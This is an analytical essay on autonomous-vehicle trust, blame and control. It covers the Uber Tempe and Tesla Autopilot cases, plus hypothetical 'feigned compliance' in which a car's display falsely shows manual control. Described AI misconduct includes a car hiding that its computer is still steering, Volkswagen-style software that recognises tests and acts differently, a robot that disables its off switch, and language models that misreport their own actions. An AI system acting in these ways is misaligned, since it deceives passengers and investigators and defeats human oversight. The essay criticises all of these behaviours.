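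This gives a company a reason to change passengers' situation rather than their beliefs about it. A door that visibly opens from inside once the car has stopped makes people feel less trapped, and hearing a human voice promptly makes them feel less alone. A false message might have the same effect for a while, but the passenger would still be trapped and alone.

In many emergencies people move too slowly. Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime (1991) compared ways of evacuating an underground station in Newcastle. The station took almost 15 minutes to clear when there was only an alarm bell, but less than six when passengers heard announcements explaining what had happened and where to go. Many people who heard only the bell stayed where they were or carried on with their journey, presumably because they did not realise that anything was wrong.

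The exercises tested each version only once, at one station and without a real fire, so some of the difference may be due to who happened to be there. The best announcements also combined the truth with clear instructions, so they can't show how much each contributed. Even so, passengers who heard there was an emergency left faster and did not stampede.

False or mistaken reassurance can be deadly when people need to leave. When the South Korean ferry *Sewol* began to capsize in April 2014, the crew repeatedly told passengers to stay where they were. More than 300 people died, most of them teenagers on a school trip, and many had done as they were told. The crew may not have been trying to deceive anyone, but staying put was as dangerous for the passengers as it would have been if the crew had lied.

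Truthful information alone can also calm people. Telch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which patients with panic disorder took a breath of air containing 50 per cent carbon dioxide. Those who had heard a full explanation of how it would feel were less likely to panic than those who had heard none. In the 1999 experiment, reassurance had no such benefit over a longer exposure, so the effect may be modest or brief. But it costs a robotaxi company almost nothing to tell first-time riders that the car sometimes brakes hard for things they haven't noticed, and how that will feel.

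### Detailed explanations that reveal mistakes

A car can explain its actions vaguely instead of lying to passengers or telling them everything. *A Transparency Paradox* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 39 people in the Oxford simulator. Each person wore a virtual-reality headset and took three automated rides of about four minutes through a city while a voice explained what the car was doing. On one ride the explanations were vague. The voice said the car was stopping "because of the traffic sign" and called every cyclist and van a "vehicle". On the other two rides the explanations were detailed and revealed whenever the system had misidentified something. The passengers could not take over, and the errors never affected the driving.

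After each ride, the passengers rated their feelings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explanations | Errors the passenger could hear | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Detailed | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Detailed | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The passengers were clearly more anxious when half of the explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. They also had a stronger urge to take over than with vague explanations. Twenty-five of the 39 commented that the explanations on the ride with many errors were implausible. On that ride, for example, a voice announced that a green traffic light was switched off.

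According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations that hid errors made people feel less safe. The results do not support this, because the ratings for the vague ride and the detailed ride with one error differ by only 0.04 points. A better reading is that the vague explanations did no measurable harm to people's sense of safety and kept them calmer than hearing a long series of mistakes did.

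That is some evidence for telling passengers less, but not for lying to them, because the vague explanations were true, though incomplete. It also comes from a car whose mistakes never mattered. If a system mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, it may overestimate how fast the person will move, and a passenger who hears this mistake several times has a good reason to end the trip. Vague explanations would have hidden those mistakes from the passenger.

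Some passengers wanted more detail. One would have been more comfortable if the car had said that the light was red instead of mentioning a "traffic sign". Another felt less anxious because the general words made the car seem to understand its surroundings better. This second passenger was calmer partly because of a mistaken impression, since a car that calls everything a vehicle may be unable to tell a van from a bicycle.

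*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) had already concluded that detailed explanations make passengers want to take over more than vague ones do, even when only one of the detailed explanations is wrong. But that paper appears to use the same 39 people, so it doesn't count as independent support. If the effect is real, it may be because details give passengers something to check, which would help someone who is supposed to supervise the car but only frustrate someone who has no controls.

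One passenger said the wrong explanations made them want to keep checking that the car was making the right decisions, so they gave up looking at the buildings. A company would count that as a worse ride, but the law requires the same checking from a level 2 driver.

### After passengers find out

Most experiments on felt control ended soon after the deception, when the researchers explained it and the participants went home. They therefore did not test how people respond to a false control over repeated use, which matters to a robotaxi company that hopes its passengers will return.

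Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard (2023) studied what happens to trust after a driving assistant has lied. In their simulation, the participant had to rush a dying friend to hospital. As the trip began, a robot assistant warned that its sensors had detected police ahead, though there were none, and advised staying below the speed limit. The researchers ran the experiment with 341 people online and 20 in the laboratory.

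The lie had some effect on how people drove. In the laboratory, 45 per cent of the participants did not speed, often because they thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did. A defender of kind lies would hope for this benefit, because someone driving in a panic endangers other people.

At the hospital, the participants learned that there had been no police and asked the robot why it had given them false information. The robot gave one of five answers. It said only that they had arrived, apologised without admitting that it had lied, or admitted the lie and apologised, either plainly, with an emotional plea for forgiveness, or with an explanation that it had been worried about reckless driving. No answer fully restored trust. The bare "I am sorry", which did not mention deception, worked best. Of the three answers that included an admission, the one with the explanation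 worked best.

The bare apology probably did well because it let people assume that the robot had made an honest mistake. This creates a bad incentive, because a company whose car has lied to a passenger would do better, at least for a while, to let the passenger think that a sensor had failed. A serious crash investigation would expose the concealment, and trust might then fall further. The experiment can't show how much further, since each participant took one simulated drive and answered questions straight afterwards.

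If passengers stop trusting a message, it also becomes less useful when it is true. Suppose a fleet's cars brake hard 1,000 times, and in ten cases passengers need to get out quickly because of smoke or a damaged battery. If the cars announce "you are safe, stay seated" only in the other 990 cases, passengers can rely on the message. If the company also plays it in the ten dangerous cases to prevent alarm, the message is still accurate 99 per cent of the time, but it is wrong every time passengers need to act.

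If the policy becomes public, and 2 per cent of the passengers who hear the message in the 990 harmless cases disbelieve it and get out, people will step into traffic from about 20 cars although they were in no danger inside. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a lie meant to keep people in their seats could make more of them get out than the danger itself would have.

### Calm passengers and ready ones

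How calm a person should be depends on what they might have to do. A passenger in a robotaxi that is braking safely has little to do except stay belted, but a level 2 driver has to notice when the car has missed something. The 21 drivers who hit the object on Volvo's test track trusted the car, so soothing music would not have helped them.

Once the car has stopped, passengers without driving controls may still need to choose the door away from the traffic, get a child out of a seat, or tell emergency crews how many people were inside. Extreme fear and the belief that nothing is wrong both make these tasks harder. The Newcastle exercises suggest that people can take in bad news and act on it in good time if someone tells them what to do.

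A test of a reassuring message should measure how quickly and safely passengers act, as well as how anxious they feel. An experiment could play passengers either a false "everything is fine" or a calm but accurate warning, stop the car on a test track, and then tell them to get out. Passengers would probably report less anxiety at first after the false message, but they might well all get out on the correct side sooner after the accurate warning, which matters more in a battery fire.

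Controls involve less of a trade-off, because a working stop button can calm people as well as a dummy can and, unlike a dummy, works when someone tries it. A company could invite nervous riders to press it on a quiet street at the start of their first trip, so that they feel the car slow down and learn how long it takes to pull over. Some would find this slower than they had hoped and be a little less calm on the motorway, but they would know what the button could do.

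## Who is blamed when control was only nominal

A control can change who is blamed for a crash even if using it could not have affected the outcome. If a rider has tried the stop button on a quiet street, they know how to use it, and after a crash other people may ask why they didn't. People may ask the same of anyone who had a steering wheel or a "manual" button within reach when the car hit someone.

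### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to blame. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, although they had little control over what it did. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

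One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had jammed open and water was draining away, but misleading readings in the control room led operators to think too much water was flowing. They shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but newspapers mostly blamed human error.

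Elish finds a similar pattern in aviation. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot gets that time and the handover still goes wrong, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot is left to blame.

But people don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are probably most at risk of being blamed in the first days after an accident, before anyone has examined the software.

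Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The term also applies only if the operator had little control, which someone has to establish in each case.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed her. A safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, sat alone behind the wheel.

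The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the main events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). *Blind Spot* adds detail about the last second and a half.

| Time before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg, but never identifies her as a pedestrian or predicts her path | Is looking down |
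| 1.5 s | Plans to swerve around what it classifies as a stationary obstacle | Is looking down |
| A few milliseconds later | Reclassifies her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and drops the plan | Is looking down |
| About 1 s | Is travelling at about 40 mph | Looks up at the road |
| About 0.2 s | Alerts the driver that it is slowing down | Takes hold of the wheel |
| 0.02 s | Is travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

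Uber had disabled its system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. It had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The design relied on the safety driver to brake hard in an emergency, but the car did not alert her until it was about four metres from Herzberg. The car approached at 45 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² from that speed needs about 29 metres to stop, so someone had to start braking about a second and a half before impact.

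The alert was useless, but the safety driver could have seen the road without it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and a failure to deal with complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Other factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

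The NTSB does not assign legal blame. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury charged Uber's safety driver with negligent homicide. Police believed she had been watching a television programme, while her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and had looked down at work messages. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

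The safety driver had a working brake and probably enough time to use it, so her control was more than nominal. The case fits Elish's idea better in its consequences, because investigators found serious failures by both the company and the driver, but only the driver was convicted.

### A foot on the accelerator

The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* had even more control. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

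McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to expect too much of it.

In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensatory damages at $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

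The override was real, since the car obeyed McGee's foot. The verdict is therefore a poor example of a moral crumple zone, but it shows that a manufacturer can still be held liable when the driver had real control and used it badly. A jury can accept that a driver was reckless and still find that the car's design or marketing made such recklessness more likely.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's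 attorney general wants the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial, or failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

### When the driver and the car both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and six colleagues varied who was in control of a car while keeping the crash the same. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the main driver made a mistake and a second driver, whose job was to step in, did nothing. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

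In one of the experiments, 779 Americans rated, from 0 to 100, how much the person in the car deserved blame and had caused the death. They rated either the car or its manufacturer in the same way. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the averages for both questions combined.

| Who was driving | Who should have stepped in | Rating of the person | Rating of the car or company |
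|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Nobody | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human | Machine | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine | Human | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine | Nobody | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Making the person in a self-driving car a supervisor rather than a passenger raised their blame rating by about 38 points. Much of that increase is fair, because the supervisor failed at a job the passenger did not have. The 16-point fall in blame for the car or company is harder to justify, since the car made the same mistake in both cases. Participants rated each party separately, so they could have blamed the person more without blaming the car or company less. They also gave a passenger who had no part in the driving a blame rating of almost 33.

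When only one party made a mistake, that party got most of the blame. In another of the experiments, a human who overrode a car that was driving correctly received a blame score of 87, compared with 16 for the car.

Ordinary people may not favour machines as much as these figures suggest. In a later experiment using realistic newspaper articles, 375 participants blamed the human about 11 points more than the machine when both had failed. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was only 2.6 points. A gap that small is weak support for Awad and colleagues' warning that juries may go too easy on manufacturers. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about mistakes by a human or a machine driving alone, and blamed the machine more.

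### The cost of having a manual mode

The human supervisors in those stories had a duty to intervene. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) tested whether people blame someone who merely had the option to take control.

In one experiment in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035 that swerved into traffic and severely injured two people. Half read that the car could only drive itself. The others read that it also had a manual mode, but that its owner had chosen to let it drive. Participants judged how morally responsible the owner was, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and who should pay for the damage.

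Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so than when the car had no manual mode. Arnestad and colleagues found the same pattern with surgical robots, software that reads X-rays and automated investment.

An experiment with 454 Americans looked for an explanation. When the car had a manual mode, participants were more likely to think that the owner had caused the accident and that it might not have happened if the owner had acted differently. They blamed the owner more even when the story said that the AI made fewer mistakes than people do. That is hard to defend as a general rule, because when the AI makes fewer mistakes, an owner who switches to manual whenever possible would cause more crashes.

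The Norwegian experiment does not isolate the effect of the button, however. Owners with a manual mode had also decided not to use it, and participants may have blamed them for that decision. A better comparison would include a car whose manual mode was unavailable on that road, so that the owner had the button but could not use it.

When Arnestad and colleagues offered 97 Americans a choice between two autonomous cars, most preferred the one with a manual mode, even though it cost 10 per cent more and the car drove better than they would. Buyers may therefore pay extra for a control that makes other people blame them more.

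### The user-in-charge in Britain

The law can settle some of these questions before a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for someone who is in a position to drive an authorised automated vehicle while it is driving itself. The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The company behind the system is responsible to the regulator for how the system drives. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for other matters, including insurance and children's seat belts.

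The immunity continues for a set period after a transition demand, or takeover request. The Act requires the demand to be noticeable and the period to be long enough for the person to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely during that period. The immunity ends when the period ends, whether or not the person has taken over. The car must still deal safely with someone who does not respond, for instance by stopping.

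In the lorry case, a user-in-charge who had received no demand would not face prosecution for failing to notice the lorry. Someone who grabs the wheel uninvited has less legal protection, because anyone controlling the car is no longer its user-in-charge and is generally responsible for their own driving. This may discourage people from intervening in a panic, but it may also discourage someone who has seen a real danger and isn't sure of it.

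The Act does not protect drivers who use driver assistance, so someone in McGee's position would still count as the driver. But it addresses one of the complaints against Tesla by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. On that timetable, private owners cannot rely on the immunity in 2026, and it will be some time before a court has to decide whether a transition demand gave someone long enough to take over.

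### What a manufacturer gains

A manufacturer can benefit from a control that hardly ever prevents a crash. Suppose a fleet without driving controls has 100 crashes over some period, and each costs the manufacturer $1 million. Adding a manual button prevents two of them and lets the company pass 30 per cent of the cost of the remaining 98 on to owners. The company now pays $68.6 million instead of $100 million, and only $2 million of the saving comes from preventing crashes. If people misused the button and it caused ten more crashes instead, the company would pay $77 million, which is still less than it paid without the button.

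These figures are invented, and manufacturers have other reasons to fit controls, including demand from buyers. Courts can also remove the advantage. Under Florida's system of dividing fault, Tesla owed only $42.6 million of about $129 million in compensation. This saved it some $86 million, but the punitive damages cost it more than twice what it saved. If the appeals court cancels the punitive damages, blaming the driver will look more profitable.

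Switching a system off just before a crash could shift blame in the same way. NHTSA guards against this in its crash statistics by requiring companies to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. A similar rule for liability would stop a manufacturer from using a last-second handover to avoid blame, although it could be unfair if the driver had been in full control for 29 of the 30 seconds.

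### When control justifies responsibility

People who had a control sometimes deserve blame. Drivers have duties, and if the law never blamed them, they would have less reason to put their phones away. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), which studied blame for an AI's wrong classifications, people blamed each party according to how obliged and able it seemed to prevent the harm. That standard is sensible if observers judge ability correctly, but the manual-mode experiments suggest that they often overestimate it.

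A person should have had three things before we blame them for failing to take over:

- *Time.* They could have noticed the danger and acted while it would still have helped. The average takeover time is too short a standard.
- *Information.* They knew whether they were supposed to be watching, what the control would do, and enough about the system's limits to realise that it might fail. This is close to the tracing condition for meaningful human control.
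- *Ability.* The control worked, and they were fit and trained to use it.

A passenger who presses a dummy stop button fails the last condition, and the owner who wakes a second before reaching the lorry fails the first. Even if McGee overestimated Autopilot, he seems to meet all three, because he knew he was not looking at the road.

The Tempe driver is harder to judge. She had too little time to act in the last second, but she had 19 minutes to put her phone away. The law often holds people responsible for putting themselves in a position where they can't act, as it does with drunk drivers. That reasoning supports blaming her for using a phone, but it would not support blaming a safety driver whose attention drifted after hours of staring at the road, because people can't reliably prevent that. The employer could have prevented such a lapse with shorter shifts or a second person.

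Applying these conditions after a crash requires good records. A log entry showing only that someone pressed "manual" doesn't establish whether they could have changed anything. The record should also include when the car warned them, when their steering and braking began to affect its movement, and what the mode indicator showed at the time.

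## Whether a car may report obedience it has not given

Feigned compliance occurs when a car signals that it has obeyed a command but has not. For example, the mode indicator could read "manual" for the last five seconds before a crash while the computer kept steering. The person in the driver's seat would spend those seconds turning a wheel that had no effect, and investigators relying on the crash log would blame that person instead of the computer. No manufacturer appears to have sold a car whose manual-mode switch works this way, but steer-by-wire makes such a switch easy to build.

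### Five seconds of "manual"

Suppose a level 4 car with steer-by-wire is doing 100 km/h in a lane that roadworkers have closed further on. The software has not detected the cones, but the owner sees them 150 metres ahead. The car will reach them in a little over five seconds.

1. At 0 seconds, the owner presses "manual". The software registers the press but keeps driving.
2. At 0.2 seconds, a chime sounds and the display changes to "manual".
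3. At 1 second, the owner turns the wheel to the right. A small motor behind the wheel supplies the usual resistance, so the turn feels normal, but the computer ignores it and stays in the lane.
4. At 2 seconds, the car still hasn't moved over. The owner turns the wheel further, thinking that the first turn was too small or that the tyres are slipping.
5. At 5.4 seconds, the car reaches the cones. The log says that a human had been driving for more than five seconds.

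In a subtler version, the computer has detected the cones and replaces the owner's steering with its own. The owner wrenches the wheel, the car moves over smoothly, and the owner believes they steered it. The display is just as false, even though the outcome is good.

The designers might have had a respectable motive. They may have expected most people who press the button at speed to be making a mistake, and feared that anyone who saw the car refuse would fight it or open a door.

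### Faults, refusals and misread displays

Several other things can leave an occupant surprised by what the car does after they press the button.

| Case | What the car does after the press | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed delay | Keeps driving until a stated condition holds, then hands over | "Automated", then "manual" |
| Open refusal | Keeps driving | "Automated", perhaps with a reason |
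| Display fault | May or may not hand over | The wrong mode, by accident |
| Misunderstood mode | What its design says it should | The right mode, which the driver misreads or doesn't notice |
| Feigned compliance | Keeps driving, or substitutes its own steering | "Manual", by design |

In the first two cases, the display is always accurate. It is also accurate when the driver misunderstands the mode, as some drivers may have done after accidentally switching off Autopilot's steering.

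A display fault is harder to tell from feigned compliance, because the two look the same from the driver's seat. They differ in what the engineers intended, which affects who deserves blame and how to fix the problem. A fault becomes feigned compliance once a company learns that its displays sometimes show "manual" too early and leaves them that way because drivers seem calmer.

### Why a refusal does less harm

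If the car had openly refused at 0.2 seconds, the owner would have known to try something else. The car needs about 48 metres to stop under hard braking, so the owner could have pressed the brake pedal as late as 3.7 seconds after seeing the cones and still stopped in time, provided the pedal worked. The owner would therefore have had three and a half seconds after the refusal to give up on the button and find the pedal.

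The owner loses much of that time to the false display, because they have no reason to look for another remedy while the first one seems to have worked. They are likely to blame their own steering before they doubt the display. A passenger who could press the stop button or call for help may also do nothing, because the person in the driver's seat appears to be dealing with the problem.

The false display also corrupts the evidence. In Britain, a false "manual" entry in the log would make the owner appear to have given up the user-in-charge's immunity, and could expose them to prosecution for what the computer did. A court might eventually discover the truth, but the owner would have to persuade it that the log was wrong.

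The false report also harms other people. If the company records the crash as human driving, its engineers have no reason to ask why the software missed the cones, and every other car with the same software will keep missing cones. An open refusal followed by a crash would embarrass the company, but it would lead the engineers to the fault.

### Cars built to pass a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of vehicles that appeared to comply with a requirement while doing something else. Volkswagen deceived regulators and customers about pollution, not about who was steering, but the case shows how a company can build a false appearance of compliance into software and how long outsiders can take to find it.

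According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American emissions limits in 2006. When those involved realised that they could not meet the limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, they decided to cheat the test. Some people at the company disagreed about the project's direction at a meeting, but a manager authorised it anyway.

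American regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car's wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds. *How They Did It*, an analysis of the software by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes one standard schedule that lasts 1,877 seconds and covers about 11 miles. Publishing the schedule makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets the manufacturer know exactly what a test looks like.

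A car that follows the schedule of an emissions test while nobody turns the steering wheel is almost certainly on rollers, and Volkswagen's software looked for that pattern. Its inputs included steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

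When the readings matched an emissions test, the car ran its full emissions controls. In normal driving it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The engineers called the two settings "dyno mode" and "street mode". Around 2012, some exhaust parts began to fail, and the engineers suspected the cars were spending too long in dyno mode. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in street mode and used the steering-wheel angle to detect tests better. The company told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

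Researchers exposed this cheat unintentionally. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use cars sold in the United States to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the emissions centre at West Virginia University. The centre's researchers put portable measuring equipment on three diesel cars and drove them on Californian roads. They also tested two of the cars on a dynamometer, as ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

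After the discovery, employees continued the deception for more than 18 months by giving regulators data and explanations meant to suggest innocent mechanical problems. According to CAFEE, the engineers confessed to California's regulator on 3 September 2015. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies over about 590,000 cars.

Contag and colleagues later examined 926 versions of the engine-control software and found potential cheating code in 406 of them. They found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, had written the code and that carmakers had enabled it by entering particular settings. The cars themselves did not decide to cheat, because people had chosen what the software would do when sensor readings matched its stored values.

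A manual-mode switch could pass an approval test in the same way. If the test always involves a dry track, a speed of 60 km/h and a driver who presses the button on a straight, software could recognise those conditions and hand over control perfectly. The test would not show what happens on a motorway bend.

Proving intent may also be difficult. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an English High Court judge, ruling on other carmakers' diesels, held that a "defeat device" must have an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the emissions controls work differently when it senses a test. She rejected most of the main allegations but made some findings against Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) predicts appeals. The ruling is about emissions law, but it suggests that a carmaker might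 defend a false "manual" display by arguing that the mismatch was a side effect of something else. A rule that forbids the false display whatever its purpose would prevent that defence.

### When to leave the switch to the human

None of this rules out an open refusal. AI researchers have worked out that whether a machine should let a person switch it off depends on how sure the machine can be and how often the person is wrong.

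*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is supposed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. A perfectly rational human allows the action only when it is good for them. Letting that human decide is therefore never worse than following the robot's own best guess, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

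People make mistakes, though. Suppose continuing is worth +10 if the robot's plan is good and −20 if it is bad, stopping is worth 0, and the human chooses wrongly at a rate *e* in either case. Let *p* be the probability that the plan is good. Deferring to the human is then worth

10 × *p* × (1 − *e*) − 20 × (1 − *p*) × *e*.

The first part is the value of the good plans the human allows, and the second is the loss from the bad plans the human fails to stop. The result is 6 − 14*e* when *p* is 0.6 and 9.8 − 10.2*e* when *p* is 0.98.

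| Policy | Plan good with probability 0.6 | Plan good with probability 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue regardless | −2 | 9.4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 6 | 9.8 |
| Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.78 |
| Defer to a human who errs half the time | −1 | 4.7 |

In the uncertain case, deferring is the best policy as long as the human errs less than about 43 per cent of the time. In the confident case, deferring is better than continuing only if the human errs less than about 4 per cent of the time, because a robot that is nearly always right has little to gain from a correction and can lose a good deal from a mistaken one.

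Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the right plan is clear and the child can't judge it. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the person's judgement.

Their own model of human error is more favourable to the human than a fixed error rate, because mistakes become rarer as more depends on the choice. That may be accurate for someone with time to think, but a driver who has just woken to find a lorry ahead may make the worst mistakes when the stakes are highest.

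The game fits a stop request better than a manual-mode switch. Pressing "manual" hands the car to a person who may drive well or badly, so it doesn't produce a safe outcome worth 0. Stopping in a live motorway lane isn't worth 0 either. A designer would have to set different values for each control and each kind of road.

This calculation is circular in the same way as letting suspect software judge an override, because that software also has to estimate the probability. If it puts the probability at 0.98 when only 60 per cent of such plans are good, continuing loses 2 points on average, while deferring to a human who errs 10 per cent of the time gains 4.6. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a related mathematical result, in which a robot that allows for no uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is imperfect. It therefore recommends that developers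 avoid machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

### Orders that the machine has no way to explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order literally with one that learns from a series of orders what its owner wants. If the owner is imperfect and the robot's model of the owner is right, the learning robot does better on average, but only because it sometimes disobeys. Milli and colleagues say that a car should defer to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child turn on manual mode by accident.

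The result depends on the robot having the right model of what its owner wants. If the model leaves out something the owner cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should. Suppose a car's software represents a passenger's wishes only in terms of speed, comfort and arrival time, and the passenger presses STOP because the cabin is filling with smoke. No combination of those three wishes would explain the order, so the software would treat it as a mistake.

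Adding more features to the model, even irrelevant ones, makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues also suggest checking whether the robot follows a person's first order. With one of the learning methods they study, it nearly always should, so if it doesn't, the model is probably missing something. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

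A company could apply this to robotaxis fairly easily. The car would obey the first stop request of a trip unless stopping was plainly dangerous, and an engineer would review any request whose cause the software could not identify.

### A false report is another matter

Both papers can justify a refusal, but neither covers false reports. In the off-switch game, a robot that proposes an action and gets permission carries it out "as promised". In the model Milli and colleagues use, the robot chooses an action after each order and sends no message about whether it has obeyed.

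The game can include a false report, in which the robot displays "off" but continues. In the confident case this is worth 9.4, the same as continuing openly, so the false report makes a difference only if it changes what the human does next.

Suppose the robot is a car that refuses openly, and some passengers respond by pulling a lever that does stop it. If they pull it in half of the cases where the plan is bad, they gain 0.2 points on average. If they also pull it in 1 per cent of the cases where the plan is good, they lose about 0.1, so open refusal is worth about 9.5 and beats the false report. But if they pull it in 5 per cent of the good cases, they lose about 0.5, so open refusal falls to 9.1 and, on these numbers, deceiving them would be better.

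That is the best argument for feigned compliance, and it cannot be refuted by arithmetic alone. But all of the gain comes from keeping people away from the lever. A manufacturer with good evidence that passengers misuse the lever that often can limit its use under stated conditions and get the same 9.4 without a false display. Regulators, passengers and the company's own engineers could then challenge the limit. A false display gains even less when a child presses the switch, because the car can ignore the press and leave the display on "automated" for any adult who checks it.

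Judging a false display by a single decision also ignores its effect on later trips. Once drivers know that "manual" may be false, a careful driver will test the wheel before relying on it. If the test takes half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres before the driver does anything useful. This delay occurs at every handover, even when the display is true.

Developers of language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in 2025 and 2026 that their models sometimes gave false accounts of their own actions, mostly in tests for such behaviour. Those reports do not show that any car's driving software does this.

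### An indicator that measures the tyres

The most direct safeguard is to make the mode indicator depend on what the car is physically doing. A separate circuit could compare the angle of the steering wheel with the angle of the front tyres, and the driver's pressure on the brake pedal with the pressure at the brakes, and allow the display to show "manual" only while both pairs match. In a simpler design, the software that selects the driving mode also controls the display, so the display shows only which mode the software has selected.

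The accident at Three Mile Island shows why it matters whether a display reports that a command was sent or that it was carried out. A valve had jammed open, and its control-room lamp showed only whether the signal to close it had been sent. Operators took the lamp to mean that the valve was shut. A sensor on the valve itself would have shown that it was open.

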